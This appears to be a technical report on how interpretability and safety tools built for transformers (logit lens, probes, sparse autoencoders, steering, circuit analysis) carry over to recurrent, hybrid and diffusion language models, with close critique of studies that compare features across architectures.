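# Architectural Diversity in AI and Safety Knowledge Built for Transformers

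## What is traded when AI moves beyond the transformer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its architecture is the set of operations its layers apply and the way information moves between them. The 2017 Google paper "Attention Is All You Need" described an architecture called the transformer, and the field has mostly stayed with it. An August 2026 MIT Technology Review article, *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs*, describes transformers as the engines of every major language model on the market.

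Safety research also developed around transformers. Researchers trained small classifiers on transformers' internal activity to detect whether a model was being deceptive. Labs used transformers to work out how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and testers studied them to learn where that training tends to fail.

When AI systems share one architecture, a tool that works on one model has a good chance of working on the next. The systems also share any flaw that comes from the design itself, and whoever learns to exploit it in one system has a head start on the others. Building AI on several architectures might keep the systems from all failing together, but researchers would know each design less well and have weaker tools for studying its internals.

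Whether this is a good trade depends on how differently the designs fail and how much of the existing toolkit stops working. Both need to be tested by experiment, though models from different developers already share many of their errors, and tools often port in part. We can make a decent guess in advance about which tools will port by looking at which part of the network each one works on.

### Inside a transformer layer

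Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the layers then revise that vector one after another. They revise it by addition:

r_(ℓ+1) = r_ℓ + F_ℓ(r_ℓ)

Here r_ℓ is the token's vector on entry to layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer computes. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

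The addition matters a great deal for safety tools. Since the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added, a researcher can stop partway, apply the final matrix early, and get a rough version of the model's prediction at that depth. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) points out that the method needs only the additive form, regardless of what is inside F.

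In a transformer, a layer makes two such additions. One comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The other comes from attention, the only place where information moves between tokens. From each token's vector the attention mechanism computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token at position t, it compares the query with the key of every token s up to that point, and turns the comparisons into weights:

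a_(t,s) is proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the key and the weights for each t sum to one. The output is the average of the values v_s under those weights. In "Marie put the glass down because she was tired", the query at "she" can match the key at "Marie", and information about Marie then flows into the vector for "she".

A transformer compares every token with every other. A text of n tokens has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 tokens give about 50 million, and doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. As it writes, the model also stores the keys and values of all the tokens so far in a cache that grows with each token. In return, it discards none of them, so the third token's key and value are still available unchanged at token 900,000.

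### A memory of fixed size

Recurrent models avoid the growing cache by compressing all earlier text into a memory that never changes size. One update rule covers most of the modern ones:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

At each token, x_t is the layer's input and h_t is its memory, or recurrent state. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets what the layer writes into it, and C_t sets what the layer reads out. The output y_t goes into the residual stream, as an attention output would.

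Suppose all of these were single numbers, with A fixed at 0.9 and B at 1. A token's contribution would fade to 35% of its strength after ten steps and to 0.5% after fifty, so the layer would retain little from earlier in a long document. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, improves on this by letting the parameters depend on the input. The layer can hold A_t near 1 and B_t near 0 through a stretch of filler to preserve the state, or push A_t towards 0 to clear it when the subject changes. RWKV, another recurrent design, moved from a vector-valued state in version 4 to a matrix-valued one in version 5.

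Linear attention follows the same rule, though it comes from the other direction. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, a technical report on the Ring-linear models, write the state as a matrix that shrinks by a factor λ at each step and then gains the product of the new key and value. Unrolled, their output at token t is

o_t = Σ_(s≤t) λ^(t−s) (q_t · k_s) v_s

This is nearly ordinary attention, so the two families are closely related. The query is still compared with every earlier key, but without the exponential and with less weight on older keys. Dropping the exponential allows the whole sum to be stored in one matrix of fixed size.

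Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses a variant of linear attention in most of its layers. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head (one of the parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer) keeps its memory in a single matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, or 16,384 in total. An ordinary attention head of the same width would store 256 numbers per token, for a key and a value, so it would reach that size after 64 tokens. At a million tokens, it would store more than 15,000 times as many numbers as the linear attention head.

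Linear attention gives up some exact recall. A 128-by-128 matrix can return at most 128 independent key–value pairs exactly, and beyond that the entries interfere with one another. Han and colleagues report that linear attention performs about as well as ordinary attention on most tasks but worse at retrieval, where the model has to fetch a particular item from earlier text. They add that purely linear models often fall behind at industrial scale, and that the savings become large only beyond about 8,000 tokens.

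Hybrid models combine mostly recurrent layers, which need less compute than attention, with occasional attention layers for exact lookup. Han and colleagues used groups of M linear layers followed by one attention layer, and fitted curves of training loss against computing budget for different values of M. The hybrids consistently beat the all-attention design, and M = 7 did well at large budgets. The team chose M = 4 for a model with 16 billion parameters and M = 7 for one with 104 billion, and cut the cost of running the models by more than half compared with their earlier series. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a different linear mechanism. Its hybrid outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on short texts, on long texts and under reinforcement learning.

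Diffusion language models instead change the order in which text appears. The models discussed so far write one token after another. A diffusion model starts from masked or scrambled text and repairs it over several passes, working on many positions at once. In 2024 Stefano Ermon and two Stanford colleagues trained one that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at ten times the speed. Ermon's company, Inception, now sells a model called Mercury 2, which it says matches some of OpenAI's GPT-4 models from 2023 and runs ten times faster. Google also has a prototype. Ermon told MIT Technology Review that there is still a big transformer inside. The layers are therefore familiar, but each position has a fresh vector on every pass, and a word can depend on words to its right.

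### Four kinds of safety knowledge

Safety tools interact with a network in different places, so it helps to divide them into tools that read a model's activations, tools that change them, training recipes, and tests of behaviour. If the reasoning below is right, tests of behaviour should transfer to other architectures most easily, and anything that depends on the attention weights should be the hardest to transfer.

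Reading tools include probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property such as truthfulness in a model's activations, and sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite those activations as a sum of a few interpretable features. Both usually take the residual stream as input. Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream of the same additive form, so the mathematics of a probe can stay the same. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues expected methods built for transformers to work on these models too, and most of the ones they tried did.

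The analogy is weaker for the recurrent state. A transformer also keeps information about earlier text outside the current token's vector, but its cache has a separate entry for each token, and a researcher can trace each entry to its source. A recurrent state combines the information from all earlier tokens. A fact could stay in the state for a thousand tokens, and a probe on the residual stream might miss it until the model reads it out at a later token. Tools that use attention weights to see which token drew on which also have nothing to inspect. For linear attention, one can compute λ^(t−s)(q_t · k_s) as a substitute for an attention weight, though the layer never stores such weights separately.

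Tools for changing a model's behaviour intervene on its internal computation. To steer a model, a researcher averages its activations over examples of some behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of the opposite behaviour, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. The operation is the same in transformers and recurrent models. In recurrent models, a researcher can also add a vector to the state, which carries it forward to later tokens until it fades. Paulo and colleagues call this state steering. Other interventions depend more on the transformer's architecture. For example, a researcher can cut the connection between two particular tokens in an attention layer by setting one weight to zero. A recurrent layer has no such weight, so a researcher would have to design a new method for the same purpose.

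Training recipes change a model's weights based on its outputs. Preference training by RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs a model that can produce answers, assign each answer a probability, and pass gradients back. Any model that writes left to right can do this, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The recipes should therefore work unchanged on recurrent and hybrid models, though the software can require changes. Han and colleagues had to make the code that trains their model closely match the code that generates its answers before long reinforcement learning runs were stable, and they wrote their own linear attention routines for two standard serving systems. Diffusion models don't build an answer in one fixed order, so the probability can't be calculated as that simple product,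 and the recipe itself needs an approximation.

A training method that runs on a new architecture may still not produce the same result. Two models can learn to refuse the same prompts through different internal mechanisms, and preference training includes no check for this difference.

Behavioural tests score a model's answers to prompts without examining the network's internals, so they should work unchanged on other architectures. But testers learned where to look for failures from experience with transformers, and that knowledge may not carry over. For example, a recurrent model could lose a safety instruction from the top of a long document because later text has overwritten it, and a test made of short prompts would not catch that.

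Some newer designs would also change what evaluators can test. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the start-up Pathway, about models that learn from experience and reason in an internal space instead of in written words. Evaluators who rely on a model's written reasoning would have less to read. And if a model keeps learning after release, earlier test results may no longer describe it accurately.

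### What people are running in late 2026

Hybrids are already in wide use. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, alternates three linear attention layers with one full attention layer. The Hugging Face community article *Qwen3.5* (2026) describes this as the release's big architectural bet. The linear layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which combines a decay like Mamba's with a correction step. Before writing a new value for a key, the layer subtracts what the memory already returns for that key, which reduces the pile-up. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5* gives the layout of the 397-billion-parameter version, and Qwen's model card for a much smaller version shows the same pattern.

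Kimi K3 uses nearly the same ratio at a far larger scale, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) describes the model as essentially a scaled-up production version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, and as by far the largest open-weight model at its release.

| Model | Layers | Layers with full attention | Source |
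|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 60 | 15 | SemiAnalysis |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 64 | 16 | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 93 | 24 | Moonshot AI |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 (16 billion) | 20 | 4 | Han and colleagues |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 (104 billion) | 32 | 4 | Han and colleagues |

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's October successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same base and differs mainly in its later training, so it is a hybrid too. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba with attention, according to dimensionstp's comparison of recent designs, *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰*. Liquid AI builds small models that are 20% transformer and 80% its own "liquid" networks. Some of these models run on chips in cars, and the company reports almost 34 million downloads.

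Some of the movement is back toward the transformer. The Chinese developer MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model in June 2025 but dropped it for M2, as Raschka describes in *Beyond Standard LLMs*. Its M2.5, from February 2026, still used full attention throughout, for reliability. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformers among the ten best models on any major benchmark.

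That survey dates from 2025, and such a count would be harder to interpret now. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot AI reports 93.5 for Kimi K3, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 92.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1. (On the broader Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, K3 trails Fable 5 by 43.5 to 53.3.) Three quarters of K3's attention layers are recurrent, but it also has 24 layers of full attention. The statement that every major model runs on transformers is therefore true only if hybrids count as transformers, and the share of each type of layer is more informative than the label.

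The start-ups in MIT Technology Review's survey depart from the transformer to different degrees. Subquadratic keeps attention but computes only some of the pairs. It claims to rival leading models on a handful of tasks, though some in the industry doubt this. Manifest AI replaces attention with a rolling summary. It says it can convert an existing transformer with minimal retraining, and has converted StarCoder, an open coding model. A converted model would inherit most of what the original learned, including its flaws, so conversion is a doubtful way to gain independence. Pathway goes furthest, with a state-space design called Dragon Hatchling that solved more than 97% of over 250,000 very hard sudoku puzzles, while several leading language models solved none. Pathway's Stamirowska concedes that an ordinary model could look up information on sudoku and write a program to solve it.

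The largest closed labs are also looking for alternatives to the transformer. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026).

Hardly any of these architectural changes have to do with safety. Raschka sees a general trend towards cheaper inference, and most of the component changes in K3 fit that description. Safety researchers will have to adapt their tools to some architectural diversity whether or not they would have chosen it. It is still possible to choose how far to move away from the transformer, and in which parts of the network.

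*LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) compares Llama 3, a plain stack of repeated transformer blocks, with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and observes that developers now vary almost everything, including the residual stream. DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that Kimi K3 replaces the plain running sum with what Moonshot calls Attention Residuals, in which each layer sets how much it draws on each earlier layer. According to Raschka, this adds about 4% to training costs and 2% to inference costs, for a small but consistent gain in quality.

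That is a modest engineering change, and a developer could make it without removing any attention layers. But it alters the equation r_(ℓ+1) = r_ℓ + F_ℓ(r_ℓ), which the logit lens relies on and which Mamba keeps. At least in theory, then, the logit lens is easier to transfer from Llama 3 to Mamba than to a transformer with K3's residual path.

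## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in state-space models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on less of the architecture than the logit lens does. It needs only vectors from one point in a network and doesn't use the final matrix, so there was little reason to doubt that an SAE would train on Mamba. It was much less clear whether it would find the same features in Mamba as in a transformer.

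The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and algorithms. It predicts that sparse autoencoders will find similar features in transformers and state-space models. If the hypothesis holds across architectures, what researchers have learned about features in transformers is a decent guide to those in Mamba, a state-space model. If it doesn't, researchers can still use sparse autoencoders on each new architecture, but they will have to study its features from scratch.

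### How an SAE works

Examining a network neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions.

An SAE tries to pull those directions apart. It is a small network with one hidden layer, much wider than its input. Given an activation vector x, its encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

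f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction d_i per feature:

x̂ = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts w, b and d to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity and so favors explaining each vector with a few features. Many newer SAEs use a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token. The language model stays frozen, and training the SAE requires no labels. Afterwards, researchers or a language model examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those texts have in common.

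Nothing in these equations mentions attention, so the same code runs on Mamba's residual stream.

Researchers can compare SAE features from a transformer and from Mamba by running the same text through both models and checking which features fire on the same tokens. They can't match features by number, because an SAE numbers its features in arbitrary order. Nor can they measure the angle between two features' directions, because a direction in one model's residual stream has no meaning in another's.

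### Matching a transformer with Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison first, using Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, so their tokens line up one to one and a difference in training data can't explain a difference in features.

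The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block: 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, which has twice as many layers. They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded every feature's activations. For each Pythia feature they then searched all of Mamba's features for the closest match:

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, u_j)

Here v_i is the list of a million activations of Pythia's feature i, u_j is the corresponding list for Mamba's feature j, and corr is the Pearson correlation. For two equally rare features that are either on or off, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that each fires on about 74% of the tokens where the other does.

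The mean over all Pythia features was 0.74, which is hard to interpret on its own. An SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations will disagree somewhat. Two transformers that differ only in their random seed will also disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore measured both kinds of disagreement.

| What differs between the two sides | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
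| Only the SAE's seed (one Pythia model) | 0.81 |
| The SAE and the model's seed (two Pythia models) | 0.76 |
| The SAE, the training run and the architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

The cross-architecture score falls 0.26 short of a perfect match. Roughly 0.19 of that gap is present even when the model stays the same, a new training run adds another 0.05, and the new architecture adds only 0.02. Without the two comparison figures, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to Mamba.

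The 0.02 is probably a slight underestimate. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidate matches in Mamba's 24 layers, against 294,912 in the second Pythia, and the best match from a larger pool tends to be closer. The effect is probably small, since neighbouring layers of a residual stream carry much of the same information.

More than 60% of Pythia's features matched a feature in Mamba about as well as they matched one in the second Pythia. Over 30% had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The matches were also at corresponding depths, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to have its match near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The team found nearly the same results for RWKV, with slightly lower scores. They also found that Mamba continues repeated sequences with a circuit much like the transformer's.

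A comparison of raw neurons instead of SAE features found almost no matches between the two architectures. Earlier work had matched only 1–5% of neurons even between transformers with different seeds. The two architectures are therefore similar in the directions they use, but a researcher who compared them neuron by neuron would have concluded that they had nothing in common.

### Simple features match best

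An average over features gives a comma detector the same weight as a sarcasm detector. Wang and colleagues inspected their matched pairs and found that those with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple features, such as a punctuation mark, a digit, a prefix, or a single word. More complex features tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Below about 0.2, most features had no pattern anyone could describe.

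To check this, they had GPT-4o grade each feature's complexity from 1 to 5 after seeing the ten examples that activated it most strongly. A feature for an opening bracket scores 1, and a feature for return statements in code scores 4. Simpler features matched better across architectures.

This matters for safety because a monitor for deception or harmful intent would presumably need complex features, whereas much of the 0.74 figure comes from features that don't concern safety researchers.

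The weaker matches may, however, reflect how similarity is measured. Two features can track the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most strongly, which lowers their Pearson correlation. Complex features also match less well between the two Pythias, which share an architecture. So a correlation of 0.5 on a complex feature isn't evidence that Mamba lacks the concept.

The evidence here is more thin than negative. The study did not specifically examine features for refusal or deception, and base models of this size may have almost none. SAEs also recover only some of what a model represents, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare features SAEs miss could be the ones that differ between architectures.

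### What the 99.98% measures

Nearly two years later, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reported that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130m align with a feature in the transformer Pythia-70m. The study compared the models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, using one SAE from the middle layer of each.

They did not correlate strengths. They counted a feature as on whenever its activation was above zero, and computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair:

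J = (tokens on which both features fire) / (tokens on which at least one fires)

Each Mamba feature got the score of its best partner in Pythia, and counted as aligned if that score was above 0.35.

The best scores ranged from only 0.234 to 0.412, out of a possible 1. The paper's cutoffs come from this observed range, and its categories are meant to describe the data, not to set absolute standards. At J = 0.35, two equally common features share about 52% of their tokens. At 0.41 they share about 58%, so they still disagree on over 40% of their firings and are hardly the same feature.

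Whether these scores beat chance depends on how often the features fire. If two features fire independently, each on 1% of tokens, their expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.005, so a score of 0.35 would be well above chance. If each fires on half of all tokens, the expected similarity is about 0.33. A Pythia feature that is on almost all the time would score about 0.4 with any Mamba feature that fires on 40% of tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues report neither firing rates nor a baseline from random pairs, which they leave to future work.

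The narrow band of scores is a little suspicious. In the earlier study, over 30% of features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, which would correspond to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.9 for features that are simply on or off. Here none of the 12,288 features scored above 0.42. Perhaps counting any activation above zero as on includes a lot of weak, meaningless firing.

The 99.98% figure means that 12,285 of 12,288 features scored above a threshold chosen after the scores were known. This is consistent with the universality hypothesis, but it adds very little to the 0.74.

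The remaining three features are interesting as anecdotes. One fires on the "External links" heading at the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. The paper calls the third a "junk drawer" because it fires on slashes in archive links, the hyphen in "K-12", capital letters in the middle of a Spanish film title, and timestamps in tables. The strongest examples for its closest match in Pythia are all line breaks after a timestamp in a table.

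The paper suggests that Mamba's fixed-size memory forces it to lump rare bits of formatting together, while attention lets Pythia keep them apart. That could be true, but Mamba's SAE had 12,288 features to Pythia's 32,768, and a smaller dictionary also has to lump things together. The paper raises this objection itself and presents the idea as a hypothesis, which is all that evidence from one feature can support.

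### How much a match or a mismatch proves

Work on SAEs in transformers gives a better sense of how much noise to expect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features recurred in nearly every run, and about 10% recurred in almost none. Much longer training lowered the second figure only to a plateau of around 8%.

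A Mamba feature with no match in a transformer could therefore be an artifact of a single SAE training run. An easy remedy is to train several SAEs on each model and match only the features that recur across runs.

Although the unstable features don't recur individually, Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they span nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, positions on a map can be described by north and east or by north-east and north-west, even though the two descriptions share no direction. Two architectures could therefore hold the same information and still fail a one-to-one feature match, so comparing whole subspaces would be a fairer test than comparing single features.

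Their results also complicate the worry about complex features. In GPT-2, the explanations of unstable features were more often about surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. That looks like the reverse of what Wang, Ge and colleagues found, but they compared firing strengths across models, whereas this study compared directions within a single model. A complex feature can have a reproducible direction in one model and still correlate imperfectly with its counterpart in another. This is mildly good news for safety work, because it suggests that complexity alone doesn't make a feature an artefact.

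The type of SAE also makes a large difference. In the GPT-2 study, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty had much more stable features than TopK SAEs. At a similar sparsity, 81% of the penalty SAEs' features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, though these SAEs reconstructed less accurately. The original comparison of Pythia and Mamba used penalty SAEs, so a repeat with TopK SAEs might well find weaker matches, and someone could easily mistake the drop for an effect of architecture.

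Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that SAEs learn the same features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on fewer tokens reconstructed activations almost as well. But under a strict one-to-one match, a TopK-style SAE shared only 2% of its features with the 500-million-token SAE when trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% when trained on 50 million. For penalty SAEs, the figures were 28% and 47%.

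A "best match" can be misleading because every feature has one, even when nothing in the other model resembles it. In the same study, one moderately aligned pair consisted of a feature for medical words, particularly cancer, and a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

Even a close match may prove less than it seems to. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Language models wrote plausible descriptions for many of those features, although hardly any of the features recurred between runs. An untrained network still receives the identity of each token, so an SAE could in principle find a comma feature there. Wang, Ge and colleagues did not include an untrained Mamba in their comparisons. Adding one would show how much of the 0.74 reflects learning and how much comes from both models receiving the same tokens.

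### One dictionary for several models

Matching features after training is laborious, and several teams now train a single set of features for many models. If this worked across architectures, researchers could label a feature once and look it up in a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent model.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built such a system in two steps. First they trained a small linear encoder and decoder for each model, to translate its activations into a common space and back. Then they trained one TopK SAE with 32,768 features on that space. On the same input, any two models activated largely the same features. The Jaccard similarity of their 32 strongest features was about 0.6 (about 24 of the 32 coincided), compared with a reported chance level of about 0.001.

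By their measure, the shared SAE retains 93.8–98.8% of the usefulness of an SAE made for one model. To get this figure they replaced a model's activation with a reconstruction and measured how much worse its next-token predictions became. Writing Δ for that increase in loss, they computed

retained utility = (Δ_zero − Δ_shared) / (Δ_zero − Δ_own)

where Δ_zero is the damage from replacing the activation with zeros, and Δ_own is the damage from the model's own SAE. For Llama this gives (4.823 − 0.268) / (4.823 − 0.090), or 96.2%.

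The 96.2% score understates the damage done by the shared SAE because the baseline is zeroing the activation, which wrecks the model. In the raw numbers, the shared SAE did three times as much damage to Llama as Llama's own SAE, and nearly six times as much to Qwen3 as Qwen3's own. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a common vocabulary.

Every model connected to the system is a transformer. The training data came from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, OLMo was added later, and the further checkpoints come from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. The system has therefore not yet been tested on Mamba or hybrid models.

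Even some transformers failed the screening. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to Llama's, then tested whether the map could pick out the right text among 4,096. The models they kept succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. They excluded Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, which succeeded less than 5% of the time. Sharing an architecture evidently doesn't make two models compatible, at least under this test.

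The test may be at fault. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a common dictionary on four transformers of about a billion parameters, including a smaller Gemma-3. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared a single list of features. During training, the active features were selected using all four models together about half the time and using one randomly chosen model the rest of the time, so that each model learned to use the dictionary without the others. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained, and Gemma lost only a little more than the other models.

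Ognev and colleagues can also attach a new model to the finished dictionary, and they list "architecturally different models" among those they attached. That phrase may refer only to different transformers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use "cross-architecture" for a comparison of Llama with Qwen, which have different dimensions and tokenizers but are both transformers, and so count as one architecture in this report.

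Still, their study suggests that averages can hide differences between models. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs two models from one set of features. Its training rewards features that help with both models, so it tends to overlook features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the set for each model alone. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers accordingly. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only a single version of the Party feature, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

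An auditor would want to know about differences like these, and they arose between transformers, most likely from the training data and later tuning. Two models can match on nearly all their features and differ on the few that matter, so a high match between Pythia and Mamba doesn't establish that they would fail on the same inputs.

### Larger hybrid and diffusion models

All the direct comparisons with recurrent models so far involve networks of under 200 million parameters, but SAEs have been trained on much larger non-standard models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a public collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models. Three are ordinary Qwen3 transformers, and four are Qwen3.5 hybrids with 2 to 35 billion parameters.

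The team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after every layer, using the same pipeline for both families. Almost all of the SAEs had few or no dead features (features that never fire). To keep training stable, the team had to discard activations of extreme size, which were most common in two of the pure transformers. Training SAEs therefore seems to be no harder on hybrids than on transformers.

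The collection would also allow the missing comparison. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have residual streams of the same width, 4,096, and SAEs with the same number of features. Someone could match their features as Wang, Ge and colleagues did for Pythia and Mamba, looking specifically at those for toxicity or refusal. A good match would be informative if it came with a comparison between SAE seeds, but a poor one wouldn't prove that the architecture was responsible, because the two models belong to different generations.

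These SAEs read the residual stream and not the recurrent state, for which *WriteSAE* (2026) proposes a separate kind of SAE.

SAEs needed more adaptation for diffusion language models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with the autoregressive models Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B as baselines. A diffusion model's input is text with a random share of the words masked, so they trained one set of SAEs on the masked positions and another on the visible ones. Both sets gave usable reconstructions, and a language model could describe the features and use those descriptions to predict where the features would fire.

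Oddly, the diffusion model's loss sometimes fell when the team replaced an early layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This effect was weak or absent in the ordinary models. Researchers usually treat a small rise in loss as a sign of a faithful SAE, and it isn't obvious how to interpret a drop.

A correlation over a million tokens is easy to define when each token has one vector per layer, but in a diffusion model that vector changes from pass to pass. Anyone matching a diffusion model's features with a transformer's would also have to choose which pass to use, and the score may depend on that choice.

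## Can a recurrent model's memory be interpreted?

The features compared so far all came from the residual stream, so the comparison leaves out whatever a recurrent layer stores in its state for later tokens.

A recurrent model's state is harder to search than a transformer's cache because it has no separate entry for each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a number in the state need not correspond to any particular word or fact. Researchers also can't normally look back at earlier versions of the state. *LinearKV* (2026) notes that a model needs only the final state to continue a text, so the intermediate states don't form a lasting cache.

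Qwen3.5's recurrent layers have a second, smaller store. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes it as a short history of recent inputs, which the layer blends with the current input using a convolution (a weighted sum over the last few tokens) before computing a key or a value. Mamba has a similar convolution, which affects when information enters the memory.

### Induction, one token late

If a text begins "Ada Novak arrived" and mentions "Ada" again a page later, a language model will tend to predict "Novak" next. Researchers call this induction, and in transformers it comes mainly from two attention heads. An early head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector at "Novak" records that "Ada" came just before. At the second "Ada", a later head uses that record to find "Novak" and copies it forward.

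Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues searched for an equivalent circuit by path patching. In this example, they would run the model on the original text and on a copy with "Ada Smith" instead. They would then transplant one internal activation from the altered run into the original, let its influence travel only along chosen routes, and measure how far the score for "Novak" fell. They tested the model on randomly generated sequences, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences.

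Transplanting the recurrent state just before the second "Ada" had its main effect in layer 17 of the 130-million-parameter Mamba, where it lowered the token's score by 8 to 10 points. These scores are logarithmic, so a 9-point drop makes the token about 8,000 times less likely relative to any token whose score is unchanged. The effect was weaker in layer 20 and almost absent in most other layers.

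The team then looked for the token at which the name entered layer 17's state. Transplanting the state's input at "Novak" changed the score by about 0.01, while transplanting it one token later, at "arrived", lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. The convolution covers the current token and the three before it, so at "arrived" both "Ada" and "Novak" are available and the layer can store them as a pair. Corrupting either name's contribution to the convolution lowered the score by at least 8 points.

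The algorithm is therefore much like a transformer's, but Mamba writes the information one position late. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a second task, where the model reads about Mary and John going to a store and must identify who receives the milk. They don't know what causes the delay, since nothing in the architecture prevents Mamba from writing "Novak" at the position where "Novak" appears.

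Because of this delay, a ported tool that tries to keep a password out of Mamba's memory by blocking the write at the password itself could miss the later write that stores it. The same could happen in Qwen3.5, given its convolution, but this would need testing. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits only by inspection and did not measure how similar they are.

Circuit findings may not carry over even between versions of Mamba. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) tested the common practice of treating the units that respond most strongly to a probe as the circuit. Those units carried the causal effect in the original Mamba, but in Mamba-2, which groups its channels into heads, other units could carry it too.

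### What a hybrid keeps in its state

Induction requires exact recall, which a hybrid's attention layers can provide, so it isn't obvious what its recurrent state contributes. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) tests this in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B by erasing either the attention cache or the recurrent state after the model reads a passage, then asking it a question.

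With only the attention cache, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value or a list item, but they scored zero with only the recurrent state. The recurrent state mattered more for instructions about how to answer. When the passage said to answer only in a certain language, the models kept 70–80% of their normal compliance with the state alone and about 1% with the cache alone. A model with only the cache could correctly name French as the required language and then reply to a greeting in English.

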